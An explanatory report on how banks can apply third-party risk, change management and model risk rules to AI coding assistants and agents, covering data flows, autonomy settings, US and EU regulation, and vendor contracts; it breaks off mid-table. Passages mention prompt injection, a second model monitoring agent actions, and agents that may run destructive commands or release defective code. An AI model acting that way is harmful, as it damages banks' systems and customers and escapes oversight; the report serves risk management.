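# Applying bank third-party risk management to AI coding assistants and agents

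## How coding assistants work inside a bank, and the three sets of rules they meet

An AI coding assistant works inside the software a developer uses to write code. It suggests, explains or edits code while a person directs each step. A coding agent takes a task from a developer, then edits files, runs commands and submits the finished change itself. Banks write and maintain much of their own software, from the ledgers that hold account balances to the app on a customer's phone, and both kinds of tool can do part of that work. A bank normally buys these tools from an outside firm.

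Supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks and can require them to fix weaknesses, already had expectations relevant to such a purchase. Third-party risk management covers the outside firm, change management covers the altered software, and model risk management covers the quantitative models a bank relies on. In the speech *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026), Michelle Bowman, vice chair for supervision at the US Federal Reserve, said that banks rely on these frameworks to guide their use of AI. How well the frameworks fit depends a good deal on what the tools do with a bank's code.

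### What leaves the developer's machine

Each of these tools uses a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text and code to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. The model normally runs in a data centre rather than on the developer's laptop, so the tool has to send the text there.

The simplest case is inline suggestions in Copilot, the coding assistant sold by Microsoft-owned GitHub. GitHub's *Application card* describes how they work. As the developer types, Copilot gathers the code around the cursor, recent edits and snippets from other files open in the editor, and sends them to a model as a prompt. The model returns a proposed insertion, deletion or rewrite, which the editor displays in a distinct style. The file does not change until the developer accepts the proposal. However, the developer does not choose which snippets are sent, and one could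 come from an open settings file that contains a database password.

The request passes through a relay server on its way from the editor to the model. In a February 2025 walk-through, Microsoft (2025) explained that the relay may clean, check or slow down requests, and that the answer returns through the same relay, which may filter it. A customer cannot always avoid the relay by opening its own account with a model company. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, assembles the final prompt on its own servers, so requests pass through them even when customers bring their own access key, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

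To answer questions about a whole codebase, an assistant needs more than the files the developer has open. Cursor offers to index the code. It uploads the files in small chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer find passages with similar content. It discards the readable text once the request ends, but the embeddings and details such as file names may stay in its database. A specialist firm, Turbopuffer, stores the embeddings on Google's servers in the United States. Cursor also discloses that Exa, a web-search company, may see queries that a model wrote based on the developer's current file. In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Fireworks and Turbopuffer on Cursor's list of suppliers. A customer that signs a contract only with Cursor may therefore also send code, or data derived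 from it, to these eight companies.

A Copilot user can also change the chain of companies that process the code by picking a different model from a menu. According to GitHub's hosting list in mid-2026, the GPT models run on OpenAI's or Microsoft's computers; the Claude models on Amazon's, Anthropic's or Google's; and Gemini on Google's. GitHub and Microsoft run Kimi K2.7 Code, which the Chinese company Moonshot built and released for anyone to run, on US servers that they manage, and they send Moonshot nothing. GitHub has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which neither keeps the data from ordinary use, but it notes an exception for Claude Fable 5, whose prompts and outputs Anthropic retains to check for harmful use. A business customer has to enable that model before its developers can pick it. A bank that approved Copilot because no model company kept its code would have to decide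 again whether to allow Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can involve fewer companies. The program runs on the developer's machine and exchanges prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Under Anthropic's *Data usage* terms, the company keeps a business customer's data for 30 days as standard, offers zero retention to enterprise customers, and does not train its models on the code unless the customer opts in. A bank can also reach the same models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, though requests through Microsoft's still travel to Anthropic's infrastructure. Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript of every session to the developer's disk and keeps it for 30 days by default. The retention terms do not cover these transcripts, so a bank that has negotiated zero retention still has to look after them.

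### Three degrees of autonomy

A coding assistant that only suggests lines of code needs the least access. It reads what is open in the editor and needs a connection to the vendor. It runs no commands, and a person accepts or ignores each suggestion.

Editing on request requires more access. The developer describes a change in ordinary words, and the tool edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. To do this, it must write to the project folder and run commands on the developer's machine, usually with the developer's own permissions. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's agents, the company's command-line tool can initially access only the folder where the developer started it, and it asks permission before changing a file or running a command that may be dangerous. GitHub warns that the tool may suggest commands that delete files or format a hard drive.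 It also offers options to turn off the permission requests, either for particular tools or entirely.

Recent versions of Claude Code no longer ask the developer to approve actions by default. Interactive sessions now start in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the developer's place. That model blocks actions that go beyond the request or look like the result of prompt injection, which is text hidden in material an AI reads that the AI wrongly follows as an instruction. Anthropic cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". An administrator can turn it off for a whole organisation, and a developer can go back to approving actions by hand at any time. Because the degree of autonomy is a setting, the same product under the same licence can be a coding assistant for one developer and something close to a coding agent for another, and the bank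 cannot tell from the contract how each developer is using it.

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that completes tasks unattended, which moves the work to a temporary machine that GitHub provides. A developer assigns the agent a written task, or an automation starts it on a schedule or whenever someone files a bug report. The agent then works for up to 59 minutes. It needs to read the repository, which stores a program's code and all its earlier versions, and to write to a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. It also needs some network access and tools to run tests.

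GitHub confines Copilot's cloud agent to one repository and one branch, puts a firewall around its machine, and passes it only the passwords and keys that the customer has set aside for it. Security staff call this least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. However, administrators can tell Copilot to ignore certain files, and the cloud agent can still see and change them. A bank that had used this exclusion to keep its fraud-detection rules away from AI would have to keep the agent out of the repository that contains them.

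Unattended work also moves more code. Anthropic's cloud sessions copy the entire repository to a machine that Anthropic manages, whereas an inline suggestion sends a few snippets. GitHub's agent works only on repositories already hosted on GitHub, so those customers' code stays where it is, but the agent can now act on it.

### From the code store to live systems

A change normally reaches the main version of the code through a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another. Colleagues read the changed lines, comment, and approve or reject the request, while automated tests run on the code. After the merge, a release pipeline builds the program and installs it on the live systems, which hold real accounts and move money.

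AI-written code goes through the same process, but it is not always labeled as AI-written. When a developer accepts a suggestion, it goes into the repository under the developer's name, and GitHub points out that decisions made in an editor session leave no record unless someone saves them to the repository. The cloud agent's changes are easier to trace because they list Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author, with a digital signature and a link to the session log.

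GitHub also bars the agent from merging its own pull requests or writing directly to the main version. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked for the work, so someone else must approve it. These protections do not cover what happens after the merge. Depending on how the bank has built its pipeline, a merged change may go live within minutes or wait for a release manager. Where release is automatic, the pull request is the last step at which a person makes a decision.

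### An invented bank

The following sections use one invented example. A bank with 4,000 developers licenses a coding agent from a software company. The agent calls a model that belongs to a separate AI company, and the model runs in a cloud company's data centres.

The software company is a third party, which is any outside firm that has a business arrangement with the bank. The AI company is a fourth party, a firm that the bank's vendor relies on. The cloud company is one step further removed from the bank. The bank has no contract about the agent with the AI company or the cloud company.

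Suppose a developer on the savings team asks the agent to correct how the bank rounds interest. The agent reads the interest program, sends parts of it down the chain, receives edits, runs the tests and opens a pull request. A colleague approves it, and the evening release applies the new rounding rule to every savings account. If each developer gives the agent one such task a day, the bank's staff must read 4,000 extra pull requests a day.

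### The three sets of rules

Third-party risk management consists of the steps by which a bank selects, contracts with, monitors and leaves outside firms. It is meant to keep a bank from losing control over how outsiders do its work and suffering the consequences. In June 2023, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, replaced its 2013 guidance on the subject with joint guidance from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) (OCC, 2023). The agencies warn that third parties can reduce a bank's direct control over its activities, and they ask for the closest oversight where a vendor supports critical activities. Under their definition, a third-party relationship can exist without a contract or any payment, which would seem to include a free coding tool that one team has adopted on its own. Concentration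 risk is the danger that one provider's failure affects many functions or many banks at once, and an exit plan is a tested plan for continuing to work after a vendor is lost or dropped. At the invented bank, both terms apply not only to the software company but also to the AI company and the cloud provider it relies on.

Change management is the set of controls on software changes to live systems: review, testing, approval, release, and rollback, which means restoring the previous version when something breaks. It guards against errors that nobody caught, such as a rounding rule that takes a cent off every account, and against unauthorised changes. To prevent unauthorised changes, banks apply segregation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not also approve and release it. In July 2026, Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI),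 addressed AI in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The document warns that agents may release defective code into live systems on their own, and suggests checking AI-written code for security flaws before release and requiring approval for high-risk actions. It also recommends giving each agent a non-human identity, a separate account for a program or agent, so that the bank can limit and trace what it does. OSFI applies change management to the AI tools as well as the code they write, since a vendor's update to a model or its prompts can alter an agent's behaviour even when the bank has changed nothing.

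Model risk management controls losses from wrong or misused quantitative models. A bank uses such models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and an error in one can affect thousands of lending decisions before anyone notices. The main remedy is independent validation, in which people who did not build the model test its data, assumptions and results, and check that the bank uses it for a suitable purpose. Of the three sets of rules, this one fits coding assistants least well. A coding agent contains a model, but it produces a program rather than an estimate. Supervisors also disagree on whether the framework applies. The US agencies excluded generative AI from their model guidance in April 2026, while OSFI refers banks that use it to its model risk guideline.

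### Law, guidance and an examiner's finding

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed technology risk in finance since January 2025. It is law, so it binds every bank within its scope, and a breach can bring penalties. The American text on third parties is guidance, meaning a supervisor's published view of sound practice, and does not bind by itself. The draft that may soon replace it is also guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies published the draft in September 2026 to get away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches". The law firm expects banks to stay liable for what their service providers do when performing regulated banking activities. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on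 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

The mix of law and guidance differs from place to place:

| Jurisdiction | Main supervisors | Usual form of the expectations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC; the National Credit Union Administration for credit unions | Guidance, backed by statutory powers against unsafe practices |
| European Union | European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks, national authorities for the rest | DORA, which is binding |
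| Germany | BaFin, together with the Bundesbank | DORA, plus BaFin's own circulars |
| United Kingdom | Prudential Regulation Authority, Financial Conduct Authority | Binding rules, plus statements of what the supervisor expects |
| Canada | OSFI | Guidelines and bulletins |
| Australia | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority | Binding standards, plus practice guides |

Examiners inspect banks for the supervisor, and each of their findings concerns one bank. In the United States, their formal finding is a "matter requiring attention", a weakness that the bank must fix. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, describes such findings as informal communications that "often operate as de facto mandates". These findings have also given non-binding guidance some force, because an examiner could compare a bank's practice with the guidance and record the difference.

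Two US agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, have now narrowed that route. Under their shared rule, set out in OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) and in effect since 2 November, examiners may issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or regulation, or for certain imprudent practices. Such a practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be reasonably expected to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can raise lesser concerns as "supervisory observations", which the bank does not have to act on. An enforcement action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine, is more serious and requires a violation of law or another statutory ground, or an unsafe practice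 that has done material harm or is likely to.

If the invented bank let developers approve their own agents' pull requests, an OCC examiner would probably have to show, under the rule, how that could lead to material financial harm before demanding a fix. While the rule was in draft, some commenters argued that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The two agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that this did not match their experience as supervisors, and that examiners could still pass on observations. The commenters' argument seems stronger for software than for much else a bank does, because poor code review does no visible harm until a bad change is released. However, the rule lowers the bar for material harm as a bank's size, complexity and other risk factors increase, so a bank with 4,000 developers would probably face a stricter test than a small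 one. The larger bank may also answer to the Federal Reserve, which is outside the rule. The consultancy PwC notes in *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) that the Federal Reserve shares the focus on material financial risk but applies its own thresholds for findings.

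## Listing the tools and deciding how closely to watch them

Third-party risk management begins with a list of the bank's vendors, because the bank cannot check vendors it does not know about. The bank then ranks them by risk. The rank largely determines how thoroughly staff investigate a vendor, who approves the purchase and how often they review it. Most vendors are easy to rank. A payments processor goes near the top and an office plant service near the bottom. A coding agent is harder to place, and its rank can depend on which rules the bank follows and how it interprets them.

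### The 2023 guidance

The current US guidance is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), issued by the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC. It divides a third-party relationship into five stages: planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination. It recommends that banks keep a complete inventory of these relationships and periodically assess the risks of each, so that they notice when the risks have changed.

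An activity may be "critical", and so call for the closest oversight, if the bank would face significant risk when the third party fails to meet expectations, or if the activity could significantly affect customers or the bank's finances or operations. Each bank decides which of its activities qualify. The agencies let a bank either give every vendor a risk level or identify its critical activities first and then the vendors that support them. A bank may take plans that involve critical activities to its board, so the ranking affects who learns of a purchase in advance.

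The agencies settled on this wording after receiving 82 comment letters on a 2021 draft. The draft said one sign of a critical activity was that the relationship required a "significant investment in resources". The final guidance dropped that test as imprecise, which helps with coding tools because their price is a poor guide to the damage they could do. The agencies also rejected some commenters' requests to limit the guidance to continuous relationships or those with a written contract.

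A complete inventory is a lot of work. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group, wrote in *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026) that banks now have hundreds or thousands of third-party relationships. A bank that has 1,000 and spends one working day a year on each needs four or five full-time staff for that work. The trade groups behind the release drew on a roundtable that included sellers of generative AI and cloud services, who have an interest in quicker approvals. Even so, the resulting report, the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), acknowledges that banks and their vendors rely on the 2023 guidance to offer modern services.

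According to Reg Report (2023), Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in 2023 that she could not support the guidance and pointed to the practical aids that had accompanied the Federal Reserve's earlier version. The Federal Reserve has since proposed a separate guide for traditional community banks.

### The September 2026 proposal

On 11 September 2026, the three bank agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register four days later, and the agencies have since extended the comment period by a month. Newsroom America reports that the bank agencies plan to rescind the 2023 guidance once the new text is final, so American banks still use it for now.

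According to Morrison Foerster, the draft replaces the five stages with four components. A bank identifies and assesses its risks, oversees them in proportion to their significance, makes informed decisions about which remaining risks to accept, and sets up appropriate governance. The agencies left out the long lists of factors to consider when negotiating a contract or monitoring a vendor.

The draft also drops the concept of critical activities. Instead, it defines a relationship as "higher-risk" if its disruption could result in a non-trivial violation of law or regulation, or if its disruption could materially harm the bank's financial condition and has a material likelihood of occurring.

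Banks get more flexibility over their inventories. The agencies write that a list of third-party relationships "may be useful", and that a bank may decide not to keep extensive inventories of those that pose limited risk, such as relationships for clerical work, legal advice or physical security. Examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and departing from the guidance would not by itself be grounds for supervisory action.

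In 2023 the agencies said that a complete inventory supports sound risk management, but they did not require banks to keep one. Morrison Foerster reads the 2023 guidance as expecting a full inventory and describes the draft as a relaxation, though the difference in wording is smaller than that suggests. Still, a bank could defend an incomplete list more easily under the draft, because it could cite a sentence that allows the omission.

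This flexibility suits a cleaning contractor better than a coding tool. A bank has to assess a vendor before it can judge that the risk is limited, and a coding tool's risk can change quickly. Suppose a bank leaves an assistant that only suggests code off its list in January because it resembles other office software. In June, an update adds an agent that can run commands. Because the tool isn't on the list, nobody is due to assess it again.

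### DORA's register

DORA requires a bank in the EU to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services from outside firms, both for the individual company and for the group. The bank must distinguish the contracts that support "critical or important functions" from the rest and give its supervisor the register on request.

Under DORA, a bank's function is critical or important if disrupting it would materially impair the bank's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. A function also qualifies if its failed or defective performance would materially impair the bank's compliance with its licence conditions or with financial services law. The test applies to the bank's function, such as taking deposits, rather than to the vendor's product, so the bank must decide separately whether the product supports that function.

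That second decision determines how much of the supply chain appears in the register. If a service supports a critical or important function, the bank must also list the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service. The bank also records how easily it could replace the provider and whether it has an exit plan. For other services, the register can stop at the direct provider. So the invented bank would list the AI company and the cloud company only if it decided that the coding agent supported a critical or important function.

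Banks found the register hard to fill in. In a 2024 trial, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities analysed almost 1,000 registers, and 6.5% passed all 116 data-quality checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five, so many of the errors were probably small. Although these checks can detect a missing company identifier, they can't reveal that a bank left a coding tool out of its register.

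DORA is stricter than the American guidance, but it may miss some free tools. Its register lists contractual arrangements, whereas the 2023 American definition includes relationships without a contract. If a developer clicks "accept" on a free tool's terms, lawyers could argue about whether the bank has a contract.

### Ranking the invented bank's agent

Suppose the invented bank pays $40 a month for each of its 4,000 developers, or $1.92 million a year. If each developer costs $150,000 a year, the licences add about 0.3% to a payroll of $600 million. The bank could probably switch to a rival product within weeks, or its developers could go back to writing code by hand. A purchasing department that looked only at spending and ease of replacement would rank the vendor low.

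The savings team's agent edits the program that calculates interest, and other teams use the same agent on payments, fraud detection and the customer app. Few of the bank's more expensive vendors can change as many of its critical systems.

Under the 2023 guidance, the rank depends on which of the two permitted methods the bank uses. If the bank ranks vendors one by one, the small contract may well get a low or middling rank. If it starts with critical activities, it will list savings accounts, ask who helps build the software behind them, and find the agent. An agent that writes a faulty rounding rule has failed to meet expectations, and the fault could affect every saver.

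Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any controls, from residual risk, which remains after them. It seems safer to rank the agent by inherent risk and use residual risk only to decide whether to go ahead. The bank's developers might object that a colleague reviews each pull request, so the agent cannot do this damage alone. The review does lower the residual risk, but if the bank ranked the agent lower because of it, the bank would have a reason to spend less on oversight, including on checking that the review works. With 4,000 extra pull requests a day, the review may not work very well.

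The result is less certain under the September proposal because its definition of higher-risk depends on disruption. If disruption means an outage, the agent probably does not qualify. Developers would work more slowly for a week, but the bank would break no law and lose little money. The more serious danger is that the agent stays available and makes a harmful change, or sends customer data somewhere it should not go.

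A bank could read the draft more broadly. Morrison Foerster writes that banks would be expected to consider how large and how likely the potential harm from a relationship is. That harm could include bad code and leaks. On this reading, an agent that exposed customer data might well cause a non-trivial violation of privacy law, which would make the relationship higher-risk. An examiner might have to accept either ranking as a reasonable judgment. The agencies could remove much of the doubt by including defective performance in the definition, as DORA's test already does.

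If the invented bank were in the EU, it would have to enter the agent in its register however it ranked the agent. Savings accounts would almost certainly count as a critical or important function, but the bank could argue that they run perfectly well without the agent. For a service that supports such a function, the bank also records how heavily the function relies on it, so it could enter the agent as supporting savings accounts with low reliance. The bank would then make the AI company and the cloud company visible in the register without claiming that an outage would stop withdrawals.

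| | 2023 US guidance | September 2026 US proposal | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank lists | All third-party relationships, even without a contract | Relationships it finds useful to list; it may omit limited-risk ones | All contracts for technology services |
| What calls for closer oversight | Support for higher-risk activities, including critical ones | Possible legal violation or material financial harm if the relationship is disrupted | Support for a critical or important function |
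| The invented bank's coding agent | Low if ranked by spending, high if ranked by activity | Probably not higher-risk if disruption means an outage; possibly higher-risk on a broader reading | Always listed; critical only if the bank decides that it supports such a function |

### Ranking by vendor or by reach

Instead of ranking the vendor, a bank can rank each use of the tool by its reach: which code it can read, what it can change, which passwords it can see, and whether a person still reviews its work before it reaches live systems. The 2023 guidance from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC allows this approach. It suggests a vendor's access to the bank's systems and confidential information as one of the factors to consider at the planning stage.

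A 2021 incident shows how ranking by vendor can mislead. Codecov sold a tool that measured how much of a program's code its tests exercised. Most customers spent little on it and could have replaced it or done without it. In January, attackers altered a script that the tool ran inside customers' build systems, where it could copy passwords and keys and send them out. Codecov learned of this on 1 April, after a customer noticed that the script did not match its published fingerprint. The software company HashiCorp had to replace the key it used to sign its releases. A ranking by price or ease of replacement would have put Codecov near the bottom, while a ranking by reach would have taken into account that its script had access to customers' passwords and keys.

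Ranking by reach also works better when customers can set a product's autonomy. Three teams at the invented bank use the agent under the same licence. The marketing team lets it suggest changes to a public website. The savings team lets it open pull requests, which a colleague must approve before the evening release. The payments team has connected it to a code repository where every merged change goes live automatically. A single rank for the vendor would be too strict for marketing or too lax for payments. With a rank for each use, the bank can reserve its closest checks for payments and move the savings team up if that team automates its release.

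This need not mean more work overall. Suppose 60 of the bank's 1,200 repositories, or 5%, hold code for critical systems. If the agent's 4,000 daily tasks are spread evenly across the repositories, about 200 a day involve critical code. The bank can concentrate on those 200, which is more realistic than scrutinizing all 4,000 equally.

Developer tools have always had a wide reach. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, handles every line of a critical system, and so does the developer's editor. If a bank ranked tools by reach alone, half of a developer's tools would be critical and the category would lose its use. A coding agent differs from these tools because it chooses what to change and sends code to outside companies as it works. A bank could therefore consider those two traits as well as the number of systems a tool touches.

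Ranking tools by reach also requires current data. A vendor's risk level might hold for a year, but a developer can give an agent new permissions in an afternoon. The bank would have to get this data from the systems that control access to its code, since a yearly questionnaire would quickly be out of date. A tool's reach also doesn't show whether its vendor is short of money, or whether several of the bank's tools use the same AI company's model.

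The bank therefore needs to list its tools by vendor, because it signs contracts with companies and must be able to leave them. Reach is the better guide to how closely to watch a coding agent. A simple way to combine the two is to give each vendor the rank of its product's highest-ranked use, but set the daily controls separately for each use. The software company would rank as critical because of the payments team, but the marketing team would not have to follow the payments team's rules.

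This also limits how much of the work banks can share. The 2023 guidance already allowed banks to use consortia for due diligence, as long as each bank weighed the results against its own circumstances. The September draft recognises consortia that collaborate on third-party risk, although Morrison Foerster presents this as an addition. A consortium could examine the software company's security once for fifty banks, but each bank would still have to check which repositories its own developers had opened to the agent.

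### AI features inside software the bank already has

A purchase normally triggers the listing process. Someone asks for money, the purchasing department sees a new vendor, and the risk team receives a form. But a vendor can add an AI feature to a product the bank approved years earlier without triggering any of these steps.

For example, in May 2025 GitLab, which sells software for storing, testing and releasing code, added AI code suggestions and an AI chat tool to its two main paid subscriptions at no extra charge. A bank that already had one of these subscriptions could get an AI coding assistant without buying anything or signing up a new vendor. Its inventory might still have listed GitLab as code storage, with a risk assessment that predated the AI features.

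The rank can go out of date in the same way. A product from the same vendor may start sending code to an AI company, and a tool that used to store changes may start writing them. The 2023 guidance includes periodic risk assessments to pick up changed risks, and the agencies warn that experience with a vendor is no substitute for due diligence on the specific activity. However, they set no interval for the assessments. If the bank reviews GitLab every January, a feature that arrives in May can run for eight months before anyone assesses it.

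Network monitoring may not reveal the feature either. If a developer opens a chatbot's website, the bank's logs show a connection to the chatbot company. But an embedded feature often sends its requests through the original vendor's servers, as Cursor does, so the logs show only a connection to a company the bank has already approved.

The bank can reduce the problem by listing AI features as well as vendors. The entry for a code repository would record whether its AI features are on, who can turn them on and which companies receive the data. If the product allows it, an administrator can keep new AI features off by default and turn them on after an assessment. The bank also needs advance notice of new features, which the contract can require.

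### Tools that nobody approved

Staff can also adopt a tool without telling anyone. A developer may install a free plug-in, or paste a faulty function into a chatbot through a personal account. The bank pays nothing, so no invoice reaches the purchasing department. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority has reported AI tools running outside approved controls, and surveys suggest such use was widespread in other industries too.

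A survey that GitHub sponsored in early 2024 covered 2,000 people who worked on software at large companies, 500 each in the United States, Brazil, India and Germany. More than 97% had used AI coding tools at work at some point. Fewer said that their company encouraged or at least allowed such tools, from 59% in Germany to 88% in the United States. If the 97% figure holds in each country, at least 38% of the German respondents and 9% of the American ones had used AI tools at work without reporting that their current employer allowed it.

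Nine per cent of the invented bank's developers would be 360 people. That is a rough guide, because the survey was not about banks, and some respondents may have used the tools at an earlier job or been unsure of their employer's policy. GitHub also sells a coding assistant, so it has an interest in showing that developers use these tools whether or not their employers have a policy.

A broader survey of 31,000 office workers in 31 countries, which Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn sponsored in early 2024, found the same pattern. Among those who used AI at work, 78% said they brought their own tools. This does not show that their employers had forbidden the tools, since many companies had no policy at the time. Both surveys are more than two years old, and unapproved use may have fallen since then because many employers have bought AI tools for their staff. But the personal tools that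 developers brought to work in 2024 mostly answered questions or suggested code, while those they can bring now include agents that run commands with the developer's own permissions.

A bank can look for such tools by scanning work computers for unfamiliar programs and editor plug-ins, searching network logs for connections to AI companies, and checking expense claims for small monthly subscriptions. None of these methods would catch a developer who photographs the screen with a phone. Providing an approved tool that works well probably helps too, because it removes the main reason to look for another.

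The September proposal would not require a bank to list limited-risk relationships, so the bank would have less reason to look beyond the vendors it already knows about for small, free tools. Yet a free coding agent with a developer's permissions can access as much as a licensed one. When the bank finds such a tool, it can block it to stop further transfers of code. It then has to work out which code the developer has already sent and replace any passwords in it.

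## What a bank can learn about the vendor and secure by contract

Once a bank has ranked a coding tool, it investigates the vendor (due diligence) and negotiates a contract. Banks developed both steps for products that change slowly, such as payment processing. A coding agent's vendor can answer most of the usual questions about its company but can say much less about how the model will behave. Its standard contract leaves most of the consequences of a mistake with the customer.

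A bank with 4,000 developers can probably negotiate better terms than the vendor publishes, while a small bank may have to accept the published terms.

### Accounts and audit reports

A bank asks for a vendor's accounts to judge whether the vendor will outlast the contract and could pay for a serious failure. A listed company publishes its accounts, and a private one may share them in confidence. The invented bank would read the accounts of the software company, whose costs depend on what the AI company charges. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, new list prices take effect within 30 days after Anthropic posts them. A software company that had sold the bank a year's licences at a fixed price would have to absorb the increase or switch to a cheaper model, and the bank could not tell from last year's accounts which it would choose.

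As evidence of security, vendors usually provide a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the vendor's controls over customers' data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A SOC 1 report covers controls that could affect customers' financial statements. Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings* lists SOC 1 Type II and SOC 2 Type II reports for Copilot's two business plans. OpenAI supplied its latest audit reports once a year, on request and in confidence, under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, which it has since revised.

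These reports are good evidence on matters such as whether a vendor closes the accounts of employees who leave, but poor evidence about a model. An auditor can confirm that the vendor followed its procedure for approving a new model even if that model makes more rounding errors than the old one. The reports also cover a past period, so if a bank reads one in March for the year to September, the agent may already use a model that did not exist when the auditor did the work.

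Preview features, which vendors release for early trial, may have less protection. Microsoft excludes previews from the services its listed reports cover. OpenAI warned in its 2025 agreement that beta services had not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services. GitHub's data protection agreement covers certain previews from a listed date, which was 27 October 2025 for Copilot's command-line tool. A bank that relies on audit reports and data agreements therefore has a good reason to keep preview features off.

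### Data, inspections and incidents

A bank should ask who can read its code, how long copies are kept and whether anyone trains a model on them. Vendors now answer these questions fairly well. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, treat a customer's prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. However, retention can vary within one product. Under Microsoft's terms, GitHub deletes a prompt sent from the code editor once Copilot has produced its suggestion, but it keeps prompts sent from tools outside the editor, such as the command-line tool.

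A bank can find out much less about the data used to train the model. It might want to know whether the code in that data was full of security flaws or came with licences that restrict its reuse. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) warn that code from its tools may be subject to other people's licences, including open-source ones. This warning gives the bank a reason to scan the code, but it does not identify whose code the model might reproduce. In their May 2026 report, the Consumer Bankers Association and three other trade groups accept that even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to supply full information about a model's development, because many AI systems are so opaque.

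A right to audit lets a bank check a vendor's answers for itself. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) allows one audit a year to the extent that data protection law requires an audit, and the customer pays for it. The audit must be needed to confirm that OpenAI handles the customer's personal data as agreed. Where the law permits, OpenAI may offer a summary of its audit reports instead. A bank could not use this right to examine how OpenAI tests a coding model. Anthropic's main commercial terms contain no audit right, though they incorporate a separate *Data Processing Addendum* (2025).

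Incident notice is meant to give a bank time to limit the damage and warn its supervisor. In its data addendum, OpenAI promises notice of a breach "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The addendum also defines customer data as personal data, so OpenAI would not have to report a breach under this clause if an attacker copied only the invented bank's fraud-detection rules. A bank would need to add a clause that covers source code, and another that covers harmful actions by the agent, since deleting the wrong folder with permissions it already has may not count as a security breach.

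### Notice that the model has changed

A bank wants notice of changes so it can retest a product before relying on the new version. Under its 2025 services agreement, OpenAI had to email customers about an update only if it materially reduced what the service could do. The customer then had five business days to decide whether to terminate on 30 days' notice. A new model that was better at most tasks would not have required the email, even if it handled interest calculations differently.

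The promise about subcontractors is stronger. In its data addendum, OpenAI commits to announcing any new company that will process customers' personal data and gives customers 30 days to object. A bank could therefore have 30 days to object to a new hosting company but no contractual notice of a new model, even though the model is more likely to change the code.

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has issued non-binding guidance on AI under DORA. According to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, the guidance cites frequent updates by outside providers as one reason that large language models are hard to test. BaFin also asks for clear contract terms on subcontracting, audit, service levels and incident reporting.

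The hypothetical bank could ask for a contract that names the model version and requires the software company to give 30 days' notice before replacing it and to keep the old version running while the bank tests the new one. Vendors often announce new models and retirement dates without such a contract, but an announcement does not entitle the bank to more time. The software company can safely promise that time only if the AI company has made it a similar promise.

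### Who pays for a bad change

Anthropic supplies its services and their outputs "as is". Its commercial terms exclude liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and cap the remaining liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar cap, with exceptions that included gross negligence and willful misconduct. OpenAI's current service terms make customers responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf, and for setting suitable limits and oversight for those features.

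Suppose the software company in the example used the same cap, limiting its liability to the $1.92 million the bank pays it each year. If a faulty rounding rule took $3 from each of two million savers, the bank would owe them $6 million, plus the cost of correcting the accounts. The cap would cover less than a third of the $6 million. The bank might well recover nothing, since its own employee approved the change and the vendor never promised that the code would be correct. The 2023 US guidance advises banks to consider whether a liability cap is in proportion to the loss they might suffer. A cap based on licence fees is unlikely to be, because a coding agent costs so little compared with the systems it can change.

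Anthropic and OpenAI offer more protection against copyright and patent claims. They promise to defend paying customers against claims that an output infringes someone's rights, and the 12-month cap does not limit that promise. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's changes to the output or from combining it with other technology. OpenAI's exclusion is broader and applies if the customer has modified the output or used it with products from elsewhere. Banks routinely edit AI-written code and merge it into their own programs, so a vendor could dispute many of the claims a bank would want covered.

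### What DORA requires and what US guidance suggests

For banks in the EU, DORA makes many of these terms compulsory. Article 28 leaves the bank fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations when it uses outside technology firms. Before signing, the bank must decide whether the service supports a critical or important function, carry out due diligence and assess the risks, including concentration risk. Article 30 then lists the terms that the written contract must contain:

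| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for a critical or important function |
|---|---|---|
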